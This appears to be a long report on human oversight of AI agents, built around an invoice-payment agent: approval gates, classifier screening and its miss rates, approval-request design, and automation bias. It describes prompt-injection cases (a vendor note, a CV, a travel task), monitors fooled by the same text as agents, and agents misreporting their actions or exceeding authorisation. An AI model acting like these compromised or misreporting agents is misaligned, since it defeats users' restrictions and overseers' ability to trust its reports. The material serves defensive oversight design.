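The agent writes the plan before it does the work. It may later find that an invoice total has changed, or it may depart from the plan by mistake. The gate therefore has to compare each payment with the approved plan and request approval again if the account or amount differs. The plan has to list the payments, because the gate can't check them against a vague step such as "settle outstanding invoices".

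With batching, the agent does the work first and a person reviews the results together. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still awaiting the user's decision, so the user could reject them, but the result doesn't show how many users would.

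YoloFS still requires approval before sensitive reads, because once an agent has read a password, that can't be undone. Payments need similar care. The company could hold the day's payments until four o'clock, and the clerk could review them in one sitting with the supplier file open. This saves her from repeated interruptions, but it doesn't reduce what she has to read. A single approval button for 20 payments would cut the number of requests from 20 to one without making any of the payments safer, so it is better to have her decide on each payment within the batch.

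### Screening by another model

A second model can check an agent's proposed actions and allow those it judges safe without asking a person. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent systems in April 2026 and found none that relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. But from 14 August, Anthropic made this kind of screening, which it calls auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans.

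In the version Anthropic described earlier in the year, the agent can read files and edit those in the current project without screening. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, checks all other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot affect its decisions. A quick first check leans towards blocking, and a slower second check re-examines whatever the first flags. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user.

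Anthropic has published several error rates for the classifier, the last of them from the August test with paid testers:

| Test | Actions | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in its employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% wrongly |
| Real actions that exceeded what the user had authorised | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | Missed 11%; the testers missed 86.4% |

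The 17% is the most realistic estimate of how often the classifier misses dangerous actions, but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up" has not necessarily agreed to a deletion.

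Keeping an inattentive person as a second check would have added little in the August test, where the testers caught six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. Yan's participants did much better. Those who approved each action blocked about six points more overreach than the automated review did, though that gap is probably within the study's margin of error. They had only 18 decisions to make, all about everyday matters they understood, such as email and purchases. Human review may therefore compare well with screening when the requests are few and familiar.

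Nobody has shown that the rates from coding apply to payments, but they can illustrate how screening changes the clerk's work. Suppose 1% of the 380 payments that the agent makes alone each day are wrong, and the screening model misses 17% of those and wrongly flags 0.4% of the correct ones. The model would send the clerk about five payments a day, and roughly two-thirds of them would be wrong, so she would have good reason to read each one. About two wrong payments would still go out every three days.

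The screening model can also fail for the same reason as the agent. Wang and colleagues warn that text which misleads one language model may also mislead another meant to guard it. The fixed limits in the gate should therefore still apply to anything the screening model allows. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Monitoring and later review

If the company can reverse an action, people can review it afterwards instead of beforehand. The automated alerts that IMDA recommends can help reviewers find the actions to check, and other agents can do some of the monitoring. A low-priority alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a high-priority one may halt the agent until someone has examined it.

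For the invoice agent, an odd ledger entry could wait until Friday, when the accountant checks a sample, but a third payment to the same supplier in an hour should stop further payments immediately.

The main drawback is that harm may occur before the review. Someone also has to respond to the alerts, and a system that produces 200 a day will tire reviewers just as too many approval requests would. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the concerns with systems of many agents. IMDA likewise notes that it is hard to find meaningful information in the large logs that agents generate. Before adding an alert, the company should decide who will respond to it, how soon, and what that person can do about it.

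### Whether fewer requests mean less oversight

All these methods arguably reduce oversight, since a clerk cannot stop a payment she never sees. Whether she stops more wrong payments overall depends on how well the company chooses which ones she reviews.

If the clerk has a capacity of 25 and reviews all 400 of the day's payments, with the wrong ones spread evenly through the day, Turan's curve gives her an average reliability of roughly 29%. She would therefore catch about that share of the wrong payments. If she reviewed only 20 payments, she would catch every wrong one among them. Reviewing 20 is better if they include more than about 29% of the day's wrong payments.

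The conclusion is similar for a much weaker reviewer, using the rates from Anthropic's test. If she catches 17% of errors in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, reviewing all 400 catches 6.5%. To catch as many by reviewing only 20, those 20 would have to include at least 38% of the wrong payments.

A limit of S$5,000 alone might not meet either standard, because it selects payments by size, and a large invoice isn't necessarily more likely to be wrong. It does focus her attention on the largest potential losses. The other triggers, such as a new account or an invoice that doesn't match its order, select payments that are more likely to be wrong. If the company finds that most wrong payments come from the group nobody reviews, the objection holds for its system, and the company needs better triggers before it removes any more requests.

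Yan's study also supports the objection, because participants with standing rules saw fewer prompts and still approved more overreach. A shorter queue doesn't by itself make people read more carefully. The company has to give the time it saves to the remaining requests. If requests drop from 400 to 20 and the company leaves the clerk only ten minutes a day for them, it has reduced oversight, and the clerk still has half a minute for each decision.

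The number of requests can also be cut too far. Wang and colleagues argue that some decisions depend on facts that only people have and that no model can work out from its instructions. For example, a clerk may know that a supplier's owner has died and that the family is disputing who controls the account. A payment to that supplier could still pass every automated check.

The company could therefore set a low daily limit on requests for each reviewer, then adjust it after measuring how many errors reviewers catch. When a reviewer reaches the limit, the gate should pass further requests to a second reviewer or hold them until the next day. It should also alert the finance director, because a day with 90 requests instead of 20 probably means that the agent, the rules or the incoming invoices have changed.

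## Writing approval requests that reviewers can judge

With fewer requests, the clerk has more time for each one, but the extra time helps only if she can see what might be wrong. IMDA wants requests to be short and to show the risk, and it advises against sending long logs or raw data. It also suggests adding useful information, such as a confidence score. But a short request can leave out the one fact that matters, and the reviewer may not know who or what chose the facts it contains.

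### Explaining a command in plain language

When Tencent's CodeBuddy proposes a complex shell command, it adds a plain-language explanation. IMDA's example is a single dense line that runs the program `mysqldump`, passes the output to a second program, `gzip`, and uses `>` to write the result to a file whose name includes a code for the date.

The developer learns from the explanation that CodeBuddy will make a full backup of the database, compress it and save it with today's date in the file name. The explanation also states that the developer will have to enter the database password and that the command only reads the database. Someone who has never used `mysqldump` can therefore tell that nothing will be deleted from the database. Zhong and colleagues found that many coding agents' prompts show commands rather than effects, which gives reviewers less help.

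The explanation is accurate but incomplete. The `>` symbol replaces any existing file of the same name, and the name contains only the date. Suppose the developer made a backup in the morning and a faulty program damaged the database at noon. Approving this command in the afternoon would replace the good backup with a damaged one.

IMDA doesn't describe how anyone checks that such explanations are true. If the same model writes the command and the explanation, a misunderstanding or an attacker's hidden instruction can affect both. IMDA also warns that a model's written reasoning may not be a faithful account of its actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who was ordering food through an agent. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart contained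 only two.

For the invoice agent, ordinary software can write most of the request. The gate has the exact payment call, so it can put the amount and account into a fixed template and look up the account's history in the supplier file. If the model adds anything, such as its reading of a supplier's email, the request should label that part as unchecked and link to the email.

Shell commands are harder to judge, because their effects may depend on files that nobody has opened. YoloFS, a file system from Zhong and colleagues, holds an agent's changes for review and lists the files that the command modified, deleted or renamed, so the user can judge the actual effects rather than predicted ones.

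### A permitted step in a forbidden workflow

Even a true description of the next action can mislead a reviewer. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A vendor's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor. The user has permitted the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file would break the user's restriction.

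The S$18,000 fraud worked in a similar way. The change of bank account on Monday made Friday's payment dangerous, but the clerk's request covered only the payment.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, to connect the pending action with what led to it. They based it on four principles:

- Restate the user's intent. The screen quotes the original restriction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
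- Bind the review to the exact action. The screen shows the recorded tool, file and recipient, and the approval covers only that call.
- Compose the consequence. A short statement above the buttons tells the reviewer that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.
- Keep every claim checkable. The reviewer can open the events behind the statement, and the screen shows any gap in the evidence as a gap.

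The information comes from a recorder that logs the agent's actual calls and never uses the agent's own account of them. The recorder also tracks where each file came from. If *L(x)* is the set of sources behind a file *x*, and the agent writes a new file after reading files 1 to *k*, the rule is

**L(new file) ⊇ L(file 1) ∪ … ∪ L(file k)**

The new file inherits every source of every file the agent read, even if the agent copied only part of one. The software then compares the proposed action with the user's restriction and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown. The reviewer sees only the facts, not this classification.

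The inheritance rule is cautious, but it can make a harmless file look suspicious. A file that contains only totals also derives from the raw rows, so the reviewer may still have to open it to see whether it is harmless.

### Results with four interfaces

Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each person used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half of the requests were harmless and half broke the user's restriction. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement, and some had as many as 12 steps.

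| Interface | What it shows | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | The description and the precise values in the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Chronological log | The exact action, the user's restriction and every earlier step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
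| Cumulative Consent Ledger | The same facts as the log, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Showing the exact values in the call was associated with about 12 points fewer unsafe approvals and took seven more seconds. Any company with an approval gate already has those values, so showing them is probably the easiest improvement it can make.

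The benefit of organising the facts is less certain. Participants approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, the researchers estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger may therefore be no better than a complete log at preventing unsafe approvals, although people decided about five seconds faster with it. The researchers describe the results as exploratory and didn't preregister their analysis, which would have meant publicly committing to it before seeing the data.

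The ledger didn't help participants catch violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps. They approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with each display. A single statement may compress such a chain too much, and the researchers suggest adding a diagram or a step-by-step account.

Half the requests were malicious, whereas a real reviewer might see one bad request in a hundred. If the approval rates stayed the same for 1,000 payment requests, 10 of them wrong, reviewers using the ledger would stop about three more wrong payments than those using the conventional prompt, but would also wrongly reject about 58 more correct ones. At the earlier costs of S$50 per wrong rejection and S$1 for two minutes of the clerk's time, each extra wrong payment stopped would cost about S$1,000. That is worthwhile for payments above S$5,000 but not for small ones. The rates probably wouldn't stay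 the same, though, because people who rarely see a bad request tend to stop looking for one.

The volunteers also saw only true statements about consequences. In practice, software has to find those consequences, and a violation it misses won't appear on the screen. In a separate test, the ledger's software detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%) and raised five false alerts on 120 harmless cases. Of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, it detected 69 with complete records but only 51 when some records were missing. Nobody has yet tested whether reviewers notice when a consequence statement is wrong.

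When the software could block actions by itself, two small agents carried out 13 unsafe actions in 240 attacked runs, compared with 110 without blocking. They also completed fewer harmless tasks, 206 instead of 214. It would therefore make sense for the company's gate to refuse clear violations and send the clerk cases with missing evidence, noting what is missing.

### Faster reviews and false confidence

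A better display can also make people more confident in wrong answers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 participants checking the work of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants used the standard display, a long record of steps, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

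The second study compared shorter displays. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants noticed 39% of the time with a flowchart of its process and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The researchers didn't balance the tasks across the displays, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

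For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the standard display and linked each item to the evidence. Each participant judged eight finished tasks, half of which had wrong answers. The average time to identify a wrong answer fell from 271 to 230 seconds, but accuracy rose only from 35 to 37 correct judgments out of 48 (72.9% to 77.1%). The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the slight gain came entirely from fewer rejections of correct answers. Their average confidence in the mistaken acceptances was 3.6 out of 7 with the standard display and 4.8 with the new one.

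With 12 people, these estimates are very uncertain, and the interval for the gain in speed is consistent with no effect. But the design could plausibly explain the false confidence. The researchers wrote the checklist from the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a green tick.

The ledger relies on recorded events instead, and its users' confidence matched their results somewhat better. Hossain and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average of

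**(stated confidence − outcome)²**

where the outcome is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who always claims 50% confidence scores 0.25. The average was 0.143 with the ledger and 0.164 with the log. However, the score also improves when people simply make more correct decisions, so it doesn't prove that their confidence became more realistic.

Speed is also a poor substitute for accuracy when evaluating a display. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested how well 20 people understood a coding agent's work, including where it had gone wrong. They took 44 seconds per question with a visual display and 100 seconds with the agent's original log. The visual display would save a reviewer time, but the participants weren't deciding whether to approve an action.

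A visible sign of failure may help reviewers more than a tidier account of the work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed defects that caused a visible failure, but when nothing on the screen indicated a problem, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident. Many ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed it.

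The clerk might likewise check the invoice total when the problem is the bank account. The gate can compare the two account numbers and show the difference at the top of the request, where it is more likely to be seen, since reviewers seldom read everything. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review.

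### When explanations help

Explaining an AI system's advice has not helped people catch its errors as much as researchers had hoped. Explanations can even increase over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice. Hossain and colleagues cite 2021 experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues on this point. One proposed reason is that people trust advice more just because it comes with an explanation.

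Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that whether an explanation reduces overreliance depends on how much work it saves. People weigh the effort of checking against the ease of accepting the advice. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many will accept the advice without checking.

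In the first of their five experiments, 340 people looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half saw only its answer, and the other half also saw its path highlighted on the maze. The highlighting reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Describing the path in words ("left, up, right, up") did not reduce over-reliance in a medium maze, probably because people had to trace the words onto the maze themselves. In another experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more money for being right.

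The highlighted path worked partly because people could see when a wrong path went through a wall. A note that "all details match" looks the same whether or not it is true. Showing the account number on the invoice next to the one in the supplier file is more like the highlighted path, because reviewers can quickly see a difference. The company can test each line of a request by asking whether it would look different if the agent were wrong.

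A maze solution is easy to check because every wall is visible and there is one right answer. A recruiter reading an agent's reasons for ranking a candidate third has nothing so clear to check them against, and may have to read the application to judge whether they are good.

### Confidence scores

The advice on requests from IMDA doesn't explain how to check that a confidence score means anything. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right:

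**P(correct | score = s) = s**

For example, if the invoice agent gives 200 payments a score of 95%, about 190 of them should be correct. If only 160 are correct, the agent is overconfident and the error rate is 20% instead of 5%. For an S$18,000 payment, the expected loss without a review would be S$3,600, but a clerk who trusted the score would estimate it at S$900.

Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. If 1% of payments are wrong, an agent that gives every payment a score of 99% is perfectly calibrated, but those scores can't help the clerk find the wrong ones. She needs scores that are noticeably lower for wrong payments than for correct ones.

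She also needs to know what the score refers to. The agent could be 99% confident that an invoice matches its order, and be right, while the bank account belongs to a fraudster. X0PA shows recruiters a matching score for each candidate, which raises a similar problem. A score of 80 doesn't necessarily mean the candidate has an 80% chance of doing the job well. A low score might also mean the agent had little information about someone with an unusual career.

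Some evidence suggests that people make little use of such scores. In one version of an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), participants saw a percentage whenever a simulated AI was unsure of its advice. They did not do significantly better than participants who saw only the advice and an explanation.

Before showing scores to the clerk, the company should group past payments by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its payments that turned out to be correct. It should repeat the comparison for unusual payments, because a score that is reliable for routine invoices may not be reliable for a first payment to a new account. Until the company has enough data, it is better to show facts the clerk can check, such as how many times the company has paid the account.

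### What the reviewer can answer

The choice between "approve" and "reject" is quick, but it suits only a reviewer who has made up her mind. If the clerk doubts a payment, she may still approve it because rejecting it could upset a genuine supplier. A third button would let her hold the payment while she phones the supplier. The gate should pause the expiry clock for a limited time when she uses it.

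Sometimes the action is right except for one value. Amazon Web Services offers two ways to handle this in Amazon Bedrock Agents, its service for building agents. With user confirmation, the person accepts or declines the call as proposed. With return of control, the service passes the proposed call to the customer's own application, which can let the person change the values before making the call. The clerk could then correct a wrong amount without sending the whole invoice back to the agent. The company has to build the editing screen itself, and its gate must check the edited payment again.

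IMDA suggests having people edit the agent's plan in complicated cases. This involves them before the agent has done much work, but a sensible plan can still lead to a wrong payment. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable, and the researchers cite earlier work in which involving users in planning didn't produce appropriate trust. Their participants did value seeing the agent's assumptions and what it had failed to find. A plan to pay 12 invoices should therefore include a line such as "assumes that no credit note is due on invoice 7; found none in the mailbox", because the clerk may know that the assumption is false.

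A company that requires a written reason for high-risk actions, as IMDA suggests, should require one for approvals as well as rejections. If only rejections need a reason, approving becomes the easier choice. A general question such as "Why are you approving this?" invites general answers such as "looks fine". It is better to ask for a fact that the clerk can know only by doing the check, such as whom she spoke to at the supplier and on which number. She could still invent an answer, but the company can compare a sample of answers with its phone records.

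### Judging before seeing the agent's answer

A request can also make reviewers think for themselves before they see what the agent recommends. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and having a doctor consider another diagnosis before accepting the first.

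*To Trust or to Think* compared three of these measures in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants had to answer before they saw the advice and could then change their answer. Others waited 30 seconds for the advice, and others had to click a button to see it. The comparison group saw the advice and an explanation immediately.

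| Choice of which ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the advice was wrong. But people with no AI still did much better on those questions, so the measures removed only part of the harm from bad advice. Results for the three measures did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

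People resisted more of the wrong advice, but overall accuracy barely changed, so they must have done worse when the advice was right, by roughly five percentage points on the published averages. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that the measures reduced reliance on correct advice. For payments, this may be an acceptable trade when a wrong approval costs thousands of dollars and a wrong rejection costs S$50, but it would be a poor one for small, routine payments.

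Participants also found the system more complex when it used cognitive forcing. Across the experiment, the more people trusted and liked the system, the worse they did when its advice was wrong. A company that chooses its approval screen by asking reviewers which one they prefer could therefore end up with the least effective one. When the advice was wrong, cognitive forcing significantly improved performance on the full task, which included choosing a replacement, only among people who enjoy demanding thinking.

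The invoice agent's gate could use the method for first payments to a new account. The clerk would first see the invoice and the supplier file without the agent's conclusion, and answer whether the accounts match. She would then see the agent's conclusion and decide whether to approve the payment. This would probably take less than a minute. If she had to do it for all 20 daily requests, she might answer the question as automatically as she clicks the approval button, so the company should keep it for the few payments where a mistake is most likely.

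### One request rewritten

Suppose the fraudster sends the same S$18,000 invoice now that the agent can no longer change the supplier file. On Monday, an email asked the company to use a new account, and nobody has confirmed the change. On Friday, the agent proposes paying the invoice into the new account. The table compares a poor approval request for this payment with a better one. The supplier, Harbour Paper, is invented.

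| Field | Poor request | Better request | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Pay Harbour Paper S$18,000 | Pay S$18,000 to Harbour Paper, account ending 4471, for invoice 2207 | The gate's saved copy of the call |
| Reason for asking | Missing | Amount above S$5,000; first payment to this account | The gate's policy |
| Company rule | Missing | "Confirm a new account by phoning a number already on file" | The policy, word for word |
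| Account check | "All details match" | On the invoice: ending 4471. On file: ending 2086, paid 31 times since 2023 | The invoice and the supplier file |
| Consequence | Missing | The money would go to an account first named in Monday's email, which nobody has confirmed | The email log and supplier file, joined by a fixed template |
| Missing evidence | Missing | No record of a call to the supplier | The finance team's call record |
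| Possible loss | Missing | S$18,000, which the bank may be unable to recover | The amount and the type of payment |
| Confidence | "98% confident" | Left out until the company has tested the scores | None |
| Agent's comments | Mixed in with the facts | At the end, labelled "written by the agent, not checked" | The model |
| Evidence | Missing | Links to the invoice, the order, Monday's email and the supplier's record | The original documents |
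| Answer | Approve or reject | Reject, hold, or approve after entering whom the clerk phoned and on which number | The clerk |

The clerk can't tell whether the note that "all details match" is an error or refers only to the order number and the amount. In the better request, she can see the problem from the two account numbers and knows from the company rule what to do about it. The phone number has to come from the supplier file, because a number on the invoice or in Monday's email would probably reach the fraudster.

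The better request is longer, so it should start with the action, the two account numbers and the consequence, and link to the documents. A fixed template can include the consequence here because the company already knows that an unconfirmed account is dangerous. It won't cover a problem that nobody has anticipated, so the clerk still needs access to the full record.

A request to pay S$9,000 into the account that Harbour Paper has used since 2023 would need only the action, the reason for asking, the account's history and the links. If the gate also put a warning about new accounts on that request, the clerk would soon learn to ignore the warning.

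## Preparing reviewers to resist automation bias

The better request for the Harbour Paper payment shows the clerk that the account on the invoice differs from the one on file. She could still approve it, assuming the agent had a good reason to use the new account. IMDA recommends training reviewers to judge such requests, but research on automation suggests that training alone won't stop people from trusting a system that is usually right.

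### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias produces errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the system's wrong advice. A clerk makes an error of omission if a supplier sends the same bill twice under different invoice numbers and she approves the second payment because the agent didn't flag it. She makes an error of commission if she approves a payment to the wrong account on the agent's recommendation, although the supplier file shows a different one.

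To avoid errors of omission, the clerk needs her own list of things to check, whatever the request mentions. She also needs to compare the agent's claims with a source the agent didn't write, so that she avoids errors of commission.

A related problem is complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little because it seems to be working. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. A clerk who answers approval requests between phone calls is in this position. The review also argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both.

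They also concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Practice alone doesn't overcome complacency, and training or instructions don't prevent automation bias. Working in a team doesn't remove the bias either, so a second clerk may help little if both clerks rely on the agent.

*Does automation bias decision-making?*, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, reports a classic experiment that demonstrated both kinds of error in a simulated flight task. The experiment compared people who had a computer to monitor the system and recommend actions with people who did the task without one. The computer was usually right, but people who used it missed events it failed to report and followed wrong recommendations even when reliable instruments contradicted them. People without the computer did better on the monitoring task.

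### How far aviation and medicine carry over

Like a pilot, the clerk has an aid that is usually right and a separate source that can show when it is wrong (another instrument for the pilot, the supplier file for the clerk). But the clerk has more time, because she can hold a payment and phone the supplier, while the pilot may have to react in seconds and keep flying.

The clerk's task is harder in other respects. She may not learn of a mistaken payment for weeks, so she gets little feedback on her decisions. A fraudster may also have designed the invoice to look right.

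AI agents are also less predictable than most cockpit automation. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the abilities of leading AI systems as "jagged" because the systems can do some difficult tasks well but fail at simpler ones. A clerk who has watched the agent reconcile a complicated annual statement therefore can't assume that it will copy an account number correctly.

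Older research on clinical systems suggests that people are less likely to question automation they believe is right at least 70% of the time, according to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*. The figure is rough, but an invoice agent that is right 99% of the time would far exceed it. Unlike a doctor, whose evidence is often ambiguous, the clerk can usually settle a doubt by checking company records.

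### People supervising AI agents

Recent experiments with language-model agents suggest that people often don't check the agents' work. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, asked 303 people recruited online to do realistic jobs with a secretly compromised agent. Each person did three of nine tasks. In one, a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking of job candidates. In another, the agent raised a competitor's price to favour one travel company. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three kinds of warning and afterwards asked whether anything had seemed unusual.

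| Warning | Tasks in which people noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every response from the agent | 20.0% |
| A dialog that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

These percentages count "unsure" answers as noticing. With only the notice at the start, participants correctly described the attack 2.7% of the time. The paper reports the percentages as shares of participants, but its totals fit shares of tasks better, since 85 of the 303 people (28%) noticed something in at least one task.

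The comparison between warnings has weaknesses. The paper's text describes three groups of about 100 people, while its tables give groups of 183, 60 and 60. All the tasks contained an attack, so the study didn't measure how often people would have reported something unusual when there was no attack. The low detection rates are still a bad sign for human approval, because nearly all the participants used AI regularly and three-quarters felt confident that they could spot its problems.

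People did better in a small study, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Dark patterns are interface designs that manipulate users, such as a box already ticked to accept advertising. The 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, doing another eight. They could pause a recording, let it play to show approval, or skip it to show disagreement.

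The paper's text reports that supervision helped people avoid dark patterns in 14 of 16 tasks, but its table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. The largest gain was for harmful default settings, which people avoided 33% of the time when acting alone and 80% when supervising an agent. Each comparison had about 11 people, so one person's choice could change a result by nine percentage points.

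Much of the gain came from caution. Participants often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, even if they hadn't recognised the manipulation. Similarly, a clerk who holds a payment because something feels wrong can prevent a loss without identifying the type of fraud, which is a good reason to make payments easy to hold.

But supervision also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of the supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did themselves. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected. The clerk could similarly check every detail of the invoice and miss that the company paid the same bill last week. Her checklist should therefore include checking something outside the request, such as the supplier's recent payments.

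### Warnings and practice with errors

Li and colleagues' results suggest that a general warning does little. Only 24% of the people who received one at the start said they had noticed it. Interrupting people worked better, but mainly when the problem was easy to check. In the cover-letter task, people noticed something unusual 6.3% of the time with the warning and 40% with the interruption. In the travel task, where checking meant comparing itineraries and prices, the figure rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Each interruption figure appears to come from about 20 people.

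Participants who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts, because they took these warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them. For the invoice agent, a permanent banner warning that AI can make mistakes would probably achieve less than the specific warning about the new account in the Harbour Paper request.

Practising on an agent's errors seems more promising, but there is less evidence for it than Li and colleagues' conclusions suggest. They recommend a "security flight simulator", in which people experience attacks safely. Among participants who noticed an attack after seeing reminders or alerts, over 90% said they would be more cautious in future, but the researchers didn't test whether they were. Because these participants had all noticed the attack, the result is little evidence about training people who miss it.

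### Teaching reviewers how agents fail

IMDA wants reviewers to learn about common agent failures, including outdated policies, inconsistent reasoning, invented facts and getting stuck in loops after an error. It also recommends refresher training and a way for users to report wrong actions so that the organisation can improve the agent.

X0PA's training for recruiters applies this advice to hiring. Recruiters learn that its agents may misinterpret an unusual career path, are less reliable when a candidate has little historical data, and may miss communication style or specialist knowledge when conducting an interview. This helps recruiters identify candidates who need a closer look, such as a parent returning to work after six years who might get a low score because of the gap in employment. The case is a good example of what to teach, but X0PA gives no figures on whether trained recruiters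 catch more mistakes.

Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion suggests a limit to such training. Training can tell the clerk what to look for, but she may still not look when the agent has been right all week. A list of failures can also make her less careful about problems that aren't on it. The company should therefore build the most important checks into the approval request as well. If the agent sometimes relies on an old payment policy, the request should show the policy's date.

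### Domain expertise

IMDA also wants reviewers to understand the work they check. As an example of the problem, it cites people who use agents to write software but lack the engineering knowledge to judge whether the code is robust.

Expertise doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will notice a problem. In Li and colleagues' study, people with advanced IT or coding skills noticed problems slightly less often than other participants under all three warnings. When they saw only the notice at the start, for example, the rates were 6.8% and 9.6%. The researchers call this an "expert's paradox" and suggest that experts focus on the quality of the output and don't question how the agent produced it.

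The evidence for a paradox is weak. Given the published group sizes, chance could easily explain the differences, even with all three groups combined. Coding skill also isn't relevant to booking a trip or reading a medical questionnaire. In one of the two coding tasks, the professionals noticed none of the attacks and the others noticed 8.1%, but these figures also come from small groups. The study gives good reason to train experts too, but it doesn't show that a company should prefer reviewers who know less.

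Self-confidence is a poor basis for choosing reviewers. People who felt very able to identify AI problems did no better than those who felt less able. PSQH reports that users who are confident in their own decisions are less prone to automation bias, but that differs from confidence in spotting AI problems. A clerk may be rightly sure that she can recognise a duplicate invoice but not know how an agent might mislead her. The company should test her on both instead of asking her to rate herself.

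### What reviewers should answer for

Making reviewers accountable can help, depending on what they are accountable for. In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they had to answer for something else, such as response time. So a company that judges its clerk by how quickly she clears her queue may not make her any more careful.

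An experiment with professional pilots was less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which they could make errors of omission and commission, and told some that they would have to account for their performance. Telling them this made no significant difference. However, pilots who felt personally accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

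Wilkins notes in a thesis on accountability that most research on the subject concerns people working with other people and surprisingly little concerns automation, so the evidence for the invoice clerk is limited. A reasonable policy is to ask her to explain how she made a sample of her decisions, including correct ones, and not to set a target for speed. She then has a reason to compare the account numbers on each invoice, because someone may ask her which ones she compared.

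### Why an agent's stated reasons are not evidence

Many language models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. IMDA warns that these steps may not faithfully reflect the model's reasoning, citing Anthropic's study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, and adds that they aren't comparable to human reasoning. Reviewers may still read them as a record of why the agent acted.

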